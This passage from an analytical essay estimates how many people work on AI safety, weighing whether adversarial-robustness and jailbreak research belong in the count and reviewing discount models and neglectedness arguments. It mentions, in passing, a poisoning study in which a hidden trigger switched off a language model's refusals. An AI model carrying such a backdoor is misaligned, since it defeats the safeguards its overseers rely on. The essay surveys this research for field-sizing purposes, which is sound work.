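The last row removes far too much, because it drops the MATS training programme and all of Google DeepMind's safety staff, many of whom work on other problems. A total of about 490 to 580 is more plausible, so a strict estimator would cut McAleese's figure by between 3% and 18%.

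Even that range is unreliable, because each organisation has only one category. Anthropic's 40 FTEs all come under interpretability, although the company also built classifiers that block requests about weapons. The UK AI Security Institute comes under evaluations, although some of its staff search for universal jailbreaks. Removing only the groups with "security" in their category would therefore keep much of the best-known work on jailbreaks in the count but exclude Gray Swan, which tests whether chatbots will help with biological weapons.

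### The academics who are missing

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a group at the University of California, Berkeley, raised a more serious objection in the comments. McAleese had counted people at organisations that call their work AI safety, rather than people who work on AI safety. Many academics do such work without using the label or belonging to a safety organisation. The count also included some employees of safety organisations who do other work, but the researcher expected the people it missed to outnumber them. Chinese research groups seemed especially underrepresented.

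McAleese's table gives CHAI 10 FTEs, while the researcher who objected put its technical staff at about 18. If every entry were too low by the same proportion, the total would be nearly 1,100 instead of 604. But one group is weak evidence for correcting all 70 entries.

McAleese agreed with the main point. He said he was using the staff of safety organisations as a stand-in for the field, and gave the example of somebody who thinks of themselves as a language-model researcher and spends part of their time on alignment. His method does not count that person. He suggested adding an "other" category for such people, like the one in his 2022 estimate, which included about 80 people.

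In the online discussion *What happened to the ‘only 400 people work in AI safety/governance’ number*, McAleese had already suspected that safety research in universities was growing faster than the number of people at new organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that helped to build the field. If so, the true total could be much higher than his model's estimate.

Another reader argued that the 2025 count was probably 50% to 100% too low. In 2022 McAleese estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but his new estimate for that year is more than 100. If each update adds people who had already been working on safety for years, the current count must be missing some too.

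This argument is weaker than it looks because McAleese also changed his method. In the old model, an organisation began with one person and grew steadily. In the new one, it has today's staff in every year since it was founded, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010. This change raises the figures for past years but doesn't show that today's is too low. It also means the field has probably grown faster than the 21% a year McAleese calculated for technical FTEs.

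### Are there rival estimates?

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of organisations for 2026. 80,000 Hours does not break down its guess of a few thousand people. Benjamin Todd, one of its founders, wrote in an online comment that he was "pretty confident" that the number of people working on misalignment was in the thousands, not the tens of thousands. He based this on knowing the organisations in the field, and said 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates that were still unpublished.

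The organisation's earlier estimate, from January 2023, was more explicit about its uncertainty. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* gives about 400 people working directly on preventing an existential catastrophe from AI, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 200 and 1,000. It adds about 800 in "complementary roles", a figure it describes as highly uncertain. Counting those roles would have tripled the total to about 1,200, before adding any robustness researchers.

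### Adding the authors of adversarial papers

An estimator who wants to include robustness researchers has no list of organisations to work from, since they are spread across hundreds of universities and companies. The alternative is to start from their papers and work backwards to people. This takes three assumptions:

1. Researchers write about 2,800 relevant papers a year, close to the number that Waseda University's list gained in just under twelve months, and all of them count as safety research.
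2. One FTE produces between one and two papers a year. In other words, all the authors of a paper together spend between six months and a year of full-time work on it.
3. None of this work is already in McAleese's total.

At two papers per FTE, 2,800 papers represent 1,400 FTEs. At one paper per FTE, they represent 2,800. The technical total then becomes

604 + 1,400 = 2,004 or 604 + 2,800 = 3,404,

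which is 3.3 to 5.6 times the original figure. If the 500 non-technical FTEs are included on both sides, the whole field grows by a factor of 2.3 to 3.5. Including robustness researchers therefore changes the headcount far more than removing the borderline groups does.

### Are one or two papers a year realistic?

Author lists give a partial check on the second assumption. The 100 highest-scoring papers on Waseda University's list for August 2026 have 484 author credits, or about 4.8 per paper. One paper has a single author and another has 17. At the average rate, 2,800 papers would have about 13,600 author credits.

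Dividing 1,400 to 2,800 FTEs among those credits gives each author between five and eleven weeks of work per paper, which is believable. On a paper with five authors, a doctoral student might spend 26 weeks, a second student eight, and three supervisors or advisers one week each, for a total of 37 weeks, or about 0.7 of a full-time year. But nobody has recorded how long these authors worked, so the check shows only that the assumption is reasonable.

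The author lists also show why the number of FTEs differs so much from the number of people. Only about 13 of the 484 names are repeats, so the 100 papers have roughly 470 authors, but there would be many more repeats over a whole year. If each person appeared on two papers on average, the 13,600 credits would belong to 6,800 people, each spending between a fifth and two fifths of their working time on this research.

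Counting all 6,800 as full-time safety researchers would make the technical field 12 times as large as McAleese's estimate. That would be an overcount, because an author list can include a professor who only commented on a draft as well as the student who ran every experiment. McAleese's method undercounts, because it excludes part-time contributors outside safety organisations.

The highest-scoring papers in the sample lean towards older topics such as image classifiers, and teams working on language models may be larger or smaller. August may also be unusual, because conference deadlines affect when researchers post their work.

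AI is a bigger reason to doubt the assumption. If AI tools now let a team produce four papers for each year of full-time work, the 2,800 papers represent 700 FTEs and the technical total grows to 2.2 times its current size. If careful experiments limit the rate to one paper for every two years of full-time work, the papers represent 5,600 FTEs and the total grows to about ten times its current size.

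### Which assumptions matter most?

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the rate at one to two papers per FTE.

| Assumption | FTEs before | FTEs added | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 604 | 1,400 to 2,800 | 3.3 to 5.6 |
| All 221 borderline FTEs are already counted | 604 | 1,179 to 2,579 | 3.0 to 5.3 |
| The safety field grew by 21% after McAleese's count | 731 | 1,400 to 2,800 | 2.9 to 4.8 |
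| McAleese missed half of the field | 1,208 | 1,400 to 2,800 | 2.2 to 3.3 |
| Only papers on language models count | 604 | 550 to 1,100 | 1.9 to 2.8 |
| Only papers on jailbreaking chatbots count | 604 | 62 to 124 | 1.1 to 1.2 |

Overlap makes little difference to the multiple because McAleese's total is so small that subtracting even a large share of it would remove little of the addition. If everyone in the borderline groups spent all their time on papers in Waseda University's list, which is certainly an overestimate, the multiple would still barely fall (second row).

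The third row corrects for a mismatch in dates. McAleese made his estimate in September 2025, but the papers are from 2026, and the safety organisations had probably grown by then.

Doubling McAleese's figure matters more, but the fourth row could count people twice. If he missed 604 FTEs, some are probably academics working on robustness, who would be counted once in the corrected total and again as paper authors. An estimator can correct for missing academics by raising the starting figure or by adding authors, but should not do both without checking the names for duplicates.

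The last two rows show that the choice of papers has by far the largest effect. These rows use yearly counts scaled up from the August titles, with about 1,100 papers on language models and about 124 on jailbreaking chatbots. The figure of 124 is too low for jailbreak research as a whole, since many relevant papers do not have "jailbreak" in their titles. Even if the true number were three times as high, the field would grow by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6.

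Someone concerned with catastrophic misuse can therefore include jailbreak defences without adding much to the headcount. The large multiples come from the rest of the list, such as papers on evading malware filters, hiding people from cameras and corrupting the training of aircraft-engine monitors.

The calculation also leaves out some of the disputed work, which would raise the total further. Waseda University's list covers research on adversarial examples, so it would miss most papers on detecting unfamiliar inputs that nobody has altered. It also misses staff who protect model weights but publish nothing, and counting them would require company records.

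These differences affect how neglected AI safety appears. If we assume, as a simplification, that one more worker's contribution is proportional to 1/*N*, where *N* is the headcount, then multiplying *N* by 3.3 to 5.6 cuts the estimated value of the next technical recruit by 70% to 82%. Adding only the jailbreak titles cuts it by 9% to 17%.

### What happens to spending estimates?

Including these researchers would probably increase spending by a smaller factor than headcount, because doctoral students do much of the robustness research and cost less than staff at AI companies and specialist institutes. For illustration, if an FTE in McAleese's count costs $300,000 a year and an academic one costs $100,000, the original 604 FTEs cost about $181 million, and the researchers who write adversarial papers add $140 million to $280 million. Spending then rises 1.8 to 2.5 times, while the headcount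 rises 3.3 to 5.6 times.

Estimates based on grant records are cruder because they usually include or exclude a funder's programme as a whole. A definition limited to accidents would include the US National Science Foundation's $10.9 million programme and exclude DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme, which is about defence against attackers. A broad definition would include both, even though much of the work on deceiving image classifiers has little to do with catastrophe.

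## Should a size estimate include this work, exclude it or discount it?

An estimator who adds robustness researchers to the technical headcount can raise it by a tenth or make it more than five times as large, depending on which papers qualify. There are four main rules for deciding:

- count everything;
- leave it all out;
- count only papers whose threat model involves frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and severe harm;
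- count everything, but give it less weight than dedicated safety work.

### Counting everything

Aidan O'Gara argued in 2023 that robustness research would limit catastrophic misuse. He said that progress on it would bring significant benefits, so it belonged among the research directions that "count" as useful AI safety research. He did not say that it was the best choice for any particular person.

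O'Gara's reasoning relied on the field's growth. He pictured 10,000 people working on AI safety later in the decade, and a field of that size can take on projects that an organisation with a dozen researchers would rightly turn down. He worried that the field's most popular topics, mainly interpretability and scalable oversight, could not absorb so many newcomers. Ryan Greenblatt agreed with nearly all of this, though he doubted that misuse was the best problem for many people to work on.

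An estimator who counts everything also doesn't have to judge what researchers hope to prevent. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* in effect treats an attack and an unfamiliar room as versions of the same problem, so a single test covers both.

But O'Gara's argument does not support counting every paper. He thought robustness should make up no more than 5% or 10% of the research that safety-focused researchers were producing at the time. If an estimator adds everyone who wrote an adversarial paper to the dedicated groups, those people make up 70% to 82% of the technical total. The figures do not contradict each other, because O'Gara was talking about how safety researchers should divide their effort, but the field he had in mind did not have that mix. A research direction can deserve a place in the field even if most of its papers have little bearing on catastrophe, and a count of everything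 would consist largely of such papers.

### Leaving it all out

One argument for exclusion is that people working on something else seldom solve the core problem. Buck Shlegeris made this argument in reply to Gavin Leech's online essay *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), which favours counting some mainstream research. Shlegeris thought that aligning AI probably requires really focused attention. He would much rather have had the previous ten years of work from dedicated safety researchers than the work from everybody else.

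*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) takes a harsher view of academic work. Its author built a database of nearly 4,000 papers, mostly by having Claude read papers that cited at least three of about 350 starting papers. The author, who had recently started learning the field, had the impression that most of the papers were not substantive and that academics write mainly to earn citations and good jobs. Claude had confidently classified these papers as AI safety, so if the impression is right, it also counts against much of the narrow literature.

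The other argument is that the work would happen anyway. One of Leech's readers was installing AI systems in hospital radiology clinics, where unfamiliar inputs were a huge problem. The reader's team had to build extra models to flag anomalies and to check that each scan showed the right body part in the right orientation. The reader said that every major company deploying such systems has similar problems and an enormous commercial incentive to fix them.

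If companies are going to solve a problem for commercial reasons, a charity may do well to spend its money elsewhere. But that is a poor reason to leave the work out of a count, because the problem is less neglected than it looks, and someone judging neglect needs to know that.

This rule's main failure is that it excludes Anthropic's weapons filter along with the adversarial clothing. Even reviewers who define AI safety narrowly do not exclude that much. Leech's own research group, Arb Research, later produced *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers technical work meant to stop future AI systems from having large unintended harmful effects. The reviewers deliberately left out misuse and secure data centres, but they included six outputs on safeguards against jailbreaks and similar attacks, three on defending against data poisoning and 57 in a category for attacks on current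 models. The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, lists monitoring for misuse as one purpose of the safeguards.

### Counting only frontier AI and severe harm

Under the threat-model rule, a paper counts if it deals with an attack or failure that could affect leading general-purpose models and contribute to a catastrophe. Experiments on smaller models also count if researchers use them to learn about larger ones.

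Google DeepMind drew a similar boundary in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which covers only severe risks, on the grounds that developers cannot wait to see such harms before deciding how to prevent them. This is a sensible place to divide the research, because a car maker can learn from each road sign its cameras misread, but nobody can develop defences against engineered pandemics by trial and error.

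The rule also removes the need to guess researchers' motives, which papers often don't state. Some research that wasn't motivated by catastrophic risk may be more relevant to it than research that was.

However, applying the rule takes judgement. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, which produced the narrow count of 2,328 conference papers, scores each paper on how centrally it addresses safety but not on its relevance to existential risk. The study reports that language models judged such relevance poorly and that even people's judgements could contradict one another.

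If grants or prestige depended on the rule, authors could also easily exploit it by adding a sentence about pathogens to an introduction. An estimator should therefore look at the attacker and the system in the experiments, as well as at the opening paragraph.

Another drawback is that the estimate would leave out almost all the image papers from which researchers learned to test defences with adaptive attacks.

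### Leech's discount

A discount is attractive because adjacent research is probably less useful than dedicated work, but not worthless. Leech started from very low estimates of the field's size, including one from 80,000 Hours in 2017 that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on how to make AI safe. He thought such figures missed academics who did relevant work for other reasons. His classic example was robustness, because a system that noise can reliably break is both unsafe and bad at its job.

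Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. He calculated the share of their work that was relevant to long-term safety as

SR = C × CS × SL + S × SL.

- C is the share of AI work that aims to improve capabilities.
- S is the share that aims at short-term safety.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety.

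The first part of the sum covers capabilities research that also helps with safety, and the second covers research on the safety of existing systems. Leech multiplied the sum by the number of academics and applied an 80% discount, so five units of adjacent work counted as one unit of work aimed explicitly at advanced AI.

He put his own guesses into an online model and invited readers to replace them. For illustration, suppose that C is 90%, CS is 5%, S is 2% (about the share of AI research that ETO counts as safety) and SL is 10%. Then

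SR = 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0065.

That is 0.65% of the academics, or 546 to 670 people. After the discount, they are equivalent to 109 to 134 dedicated researchers. A review of the field's work in 2019 included about 110 researchers, so with these values academia would contribute about as much as the dedicated field. Leech similarly argued that the two contributions were at least of the same order of magnitude.

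The table shows what happens when only SL changes.

| SL | Relevant academics | Equivalent dedicated researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55 to 67 | 11 to 13 |
| 10% | 546 to 670 | 109 to 134 |
| 100% | 5,460 to 6,695 | 1,092 to 1,339 |

SL multiplies both parts of the sum, so a tenfold change in SL changes the answer tenfold. Depending on SL, academia might add about a tenth to a field of 110 dedicated researchers, double it, or make it 11 to 13 times as large. Leech acknowledged that the academic work would have close to zero relevance if short-term and long-term safety were separate problems.

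In this example, 69% of the total also comes from capabilities research. Many of the people Leech's model counts would therefore not appear on a list of robustness papers, and an estimator who takes 80% off such a list is using only part of the model. The 80% discount leaves 280 to 560 of the 1,400 to 2,800 FTEs behind a year of adversarial papers, and adding them makes the technical headcount 1.5 to 1.9 times as large. If only a tenth of those papers bear on long-term safety, the same discount leaves 28 to 56 FTEs, and the headcount grows by 5% to 9%.

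Leech said he was confident that academia's contribution was notable, but not confident in his particular numbers. He tried to keep the estimate low by leaving out industry and ignoring some of academia's strengths, such as its supply of senior researchers who can train others. He also disclosed that he was a PhD student, which gave him a personal interest in the conclusion.

### Is 80% a large enough discount?

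Several readers thought an 80% discount was too small. Shlegeris gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right about the relative contributions. Shlegeris himself guessed that dedicated safety researchers did about 70% of the work, weighted by value, which he took to imply a much bigger discount.

The illustrative figures imply a discount of 91% to 93% for academics. If 110 dedicated researchers did 70% of the valuable work, the other 30% was worth as much as the work of 47 more. If 546 to 670 academics did that other 30%, each contributed on average 7% to 9% as much as a dedicated researcher.

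Shlegeris also pointed out that Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from two decades, but two from the dedicated field in 2019 alone that seemed more significant. Leech replied that the nine were only examples he had happened across. He agreed that weighting by value would be better than counting people, and later said his model could be extremely useful if anyone found a measure of real productivity to use in it.

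Another reader, Vojta, asked how much less useful research becomes when the researcher doesn't know that AI might pose an existential risk. Vojta thought the loss might be only 10%, but would not have been too surprised by 98%. With SL at 10%, the academics would be equivalent to 491 to 603 dedicated researchers at a 10% discount and 11 to 13 at a 98% discount, a 45-fold difference.

The right discount may also change over time. One reader suggested separating work that improves AI research in general from work on alignment itself. General tools and theory help with many problems at first, but a hard problem outside a field's main interests eventually needs people to work on it directly. The reader therefore expected the discount on mainstream research to grow unless alignment became one of the field's main interests.

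Some research might even deserve a negative weight. Another reader objected that most mainstream work either advances capabilities more than safety or advances both equally. An analogy in 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* allows for this. It represents existing biosecurity projects as arrows, with length showing how much money they receive and direction showing how well they serve the goal of preventing the worst disasters. In geometry, an arrow's contribution in a given direction is its length times the cosine of the angle between the arrow and that direction, so an 80% discount corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees. A project at 90 degrees contributes nothing, and one at a larger angle makes the problem worse.

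### Does a huge neighbouring field make a problem less neglected?

Some of Leech's critics accepted that academics did relevant work but denied that this made AI safety less neglected in any useful sense. One said it would be weird to call animal welfare well served because so many academics study animals, even though their research is relevant to questions such as which animals are sentient.

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours argued that most problems get help from neighbouring fields, so Leech's correction lowers the priority of AI safety only if AI safety gets more such help than other causes. He expected the effect to be larger for causes that look very small. AI safety might therefore look less neglected relative to climate change, but perhaps not relative to research on which global problems to prioritise. Leech answered that the absolute amount of help still matters, because people planning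 safety work need to know whether thousands of capable researchers are about to join them.

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* deals with neighbouring fields by keeping the definition consistent. It usually counts only direct effort, meaning work by people consciously focused on the problem. It accounts for indirect effort when estimating how much of the problem extra work would solve, since people in neighbouring fields may already have tried many promising approaches.

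Suppose 1,000 people work directly on a problem, adjacent researchers contribute as much as another 1,000, and 100 more people would solve 1% of it.

- **Direct count.** A 10% increase is 100 people and solves 1% of the problem, so each person solves 0.01%.
- **Weighted count.** A 10% increase is 200 people and solves about 2%, so each person again solves 0.01%.
- **Mixed count.** Combining the 2% from the weighted count with the 100 people from the direct count gives 0.02% per person, which is twice the right answer.

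Either definition works if the estimator uses it consistently. Comparisons between causes also need consistent definitions. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones. For example, malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole.

Figures for pandemic spending vary widely depending on what they include. The 80,000 Hours article on biological risks says the US government planned to spend around $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* puts American spending on biodefence in the same year at $17 billion, and cites an estimate of around $130 billion for worldwide spending on preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks. Comparing a narrow count of AI safety spending with the broadest of these figures would greatly exaggerate how neglected AI safety is.

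A single total can also hide shortages within a field. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* proposes asking how many people work on a particular solution, not on the whole problem. The narrow conference count has 298 papers on adversarial robustness but only nine on AI control, which tries to get useful work safely out of models that may be misaligned. One of Leech's readers added that only some kinds of safety research can replace each other. If safe AI requires both robustness and alignment, thousands more robustness researchers will not make up for a shortage of alignment researchers.

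*Against neglectedness* questions the whole approach, arguing that people learn more from even a shallow look at a cause than from a general preference for neglected ones. In this case, an estimator would learn more by reading a sample of the papers than by adjusting the total.

### Six papers under the four rules

The six papers in the table cover the main lines of research in dispute. Five have already appeared in this form. The sixth, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac and colleagues, 2024), is an early version of FAR.AI's study of model size. Each entry shows how much the paper adds to the count.

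| Paper | Subject | Count everything | Leave it all out | Frontier AI and severe harm | 80% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | Pattern that hides people from a camera | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Cohen and colleagues | Certificates for image classifiers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Detection of unfamiliar images | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Howe and colleagues | Attacks on language models of different sizes | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.2 |
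| Souly and colleagues | Poisoning of language models | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Filter against help with weapons | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 6 | 0 | 2 or 3 | 1.2 |

Only the threat-model rule counts the camera-pattern paper and the weapons-filter paper differently. The flat discount gives both the same weight, as counting everything does, even though it looks like a compromise.

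The study of model size is hard to classify. Howe and colleagues cite jailbreaks and a significant risk of misuse as reasons for the work. FAR.AI's summary, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, lists dangers ranging from assistants that leak private email to future models that help terrorists develop biological weapons. But many of the experiments involve tasks such as recognising spam. An estimate based on the stated dangers would include the paper, but one based on the experiments might not. The poisoning paper is easier to classify because in one of its experiments a hidden trigger switched off a model's refusals.

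Leech's method would give the weapons filter full credit, unlike the flat discount, because he counted all the work of AI companies' safety teams and discounted only academics outside the dedicated field. The drawback is that an identical filter from an ordinary university group would get a fifth of the credit. An estimator could instead choose a separate discount for each topic. Leech accepted that some subfields were more relevant than others but did not know how to weight them, and choosing the weights would take much the same judgement as applying the threat-model rule.

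The size estimate also depends on which documents an estimator collects. Redwood Research's plan for preventing biological misuse clearly passes the threat-model test, but a count of conference papers would miss it under any rule because it is an online post.

### Matching the rule to the purpose

The threat-model rule is the best of the four for judging how neglected catastrophic risk is, because it counts the people whose work most plausibly leaves less for the next recruit to do. A discounted total is a useful check. Someone who would make the same career choice whether the discount was 80% or 98% does not need to know which is right. Leech doubted that his result changed the priority of AI safety, because even the enlarged field was extremely small compared with the investment in making AI more capable.

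Tracking growth calls for a fixed list of topics, with a separate figure for each. Suppose that dedicated safety papers rise from 100 to 300 a year while adjacent papers rise from 1,000 to 1,500. Counting everything gives growth of 64%, discounting the adjacent papers by 80% gives 100%, and leaving them out gives 200%. The threat-model rule is also hard to apply over time because the frontier moves, and a language model that was among the best in 2019 would count as a toy model today. Separate figures also show how the mix of topics changes. In the narrow conference count, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

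Someone planning recruitment needs a broad count of people with relevant skills and a narrow count of those already working on the problem. Vojta pointed out that a heavy discount strengthens the case for recruiting academics. If their motives make them 98% less useful, 100 academics produce as much as two dedicated researchers, and persuading them to tackle the problem directly would raise their output to that of 100. If the discount is only 10%, their output would rise from 90 to 100. In 2026, the conference count similarly recommended improving the relevance and quality of existing researchers' work instead of only adding more people, because most growth was coming from outside the dedicated organisations.

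Where to recruit is less clear. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* suggests that a doctorate may become more worthwhile because alignment careers in universities are getting easier, or less worthwhile because academic-style safety research is becoming less neglected. But Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety research moving from universities to AI companies and to non-profits with more resources. Both trends could be real, since universities can publish more safety papers while work that needs the latest models moves elsewhere.

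A broad count that lists topics separately is safest for comparing countries, because a discount can reverse the ranking. Suppose one country has 50 dedicated researchers and 200 adjacent ones, while another has 10 and 300. The second leads by 310 to 250 if everyone counts equally, but the first leads by 90 to 70 after an 80% discount on adjacent researchers. ETO's broad count also leaves out articles published only in Chinese and research that companies or governments keep private, so it probably understates China's output under any weighting.
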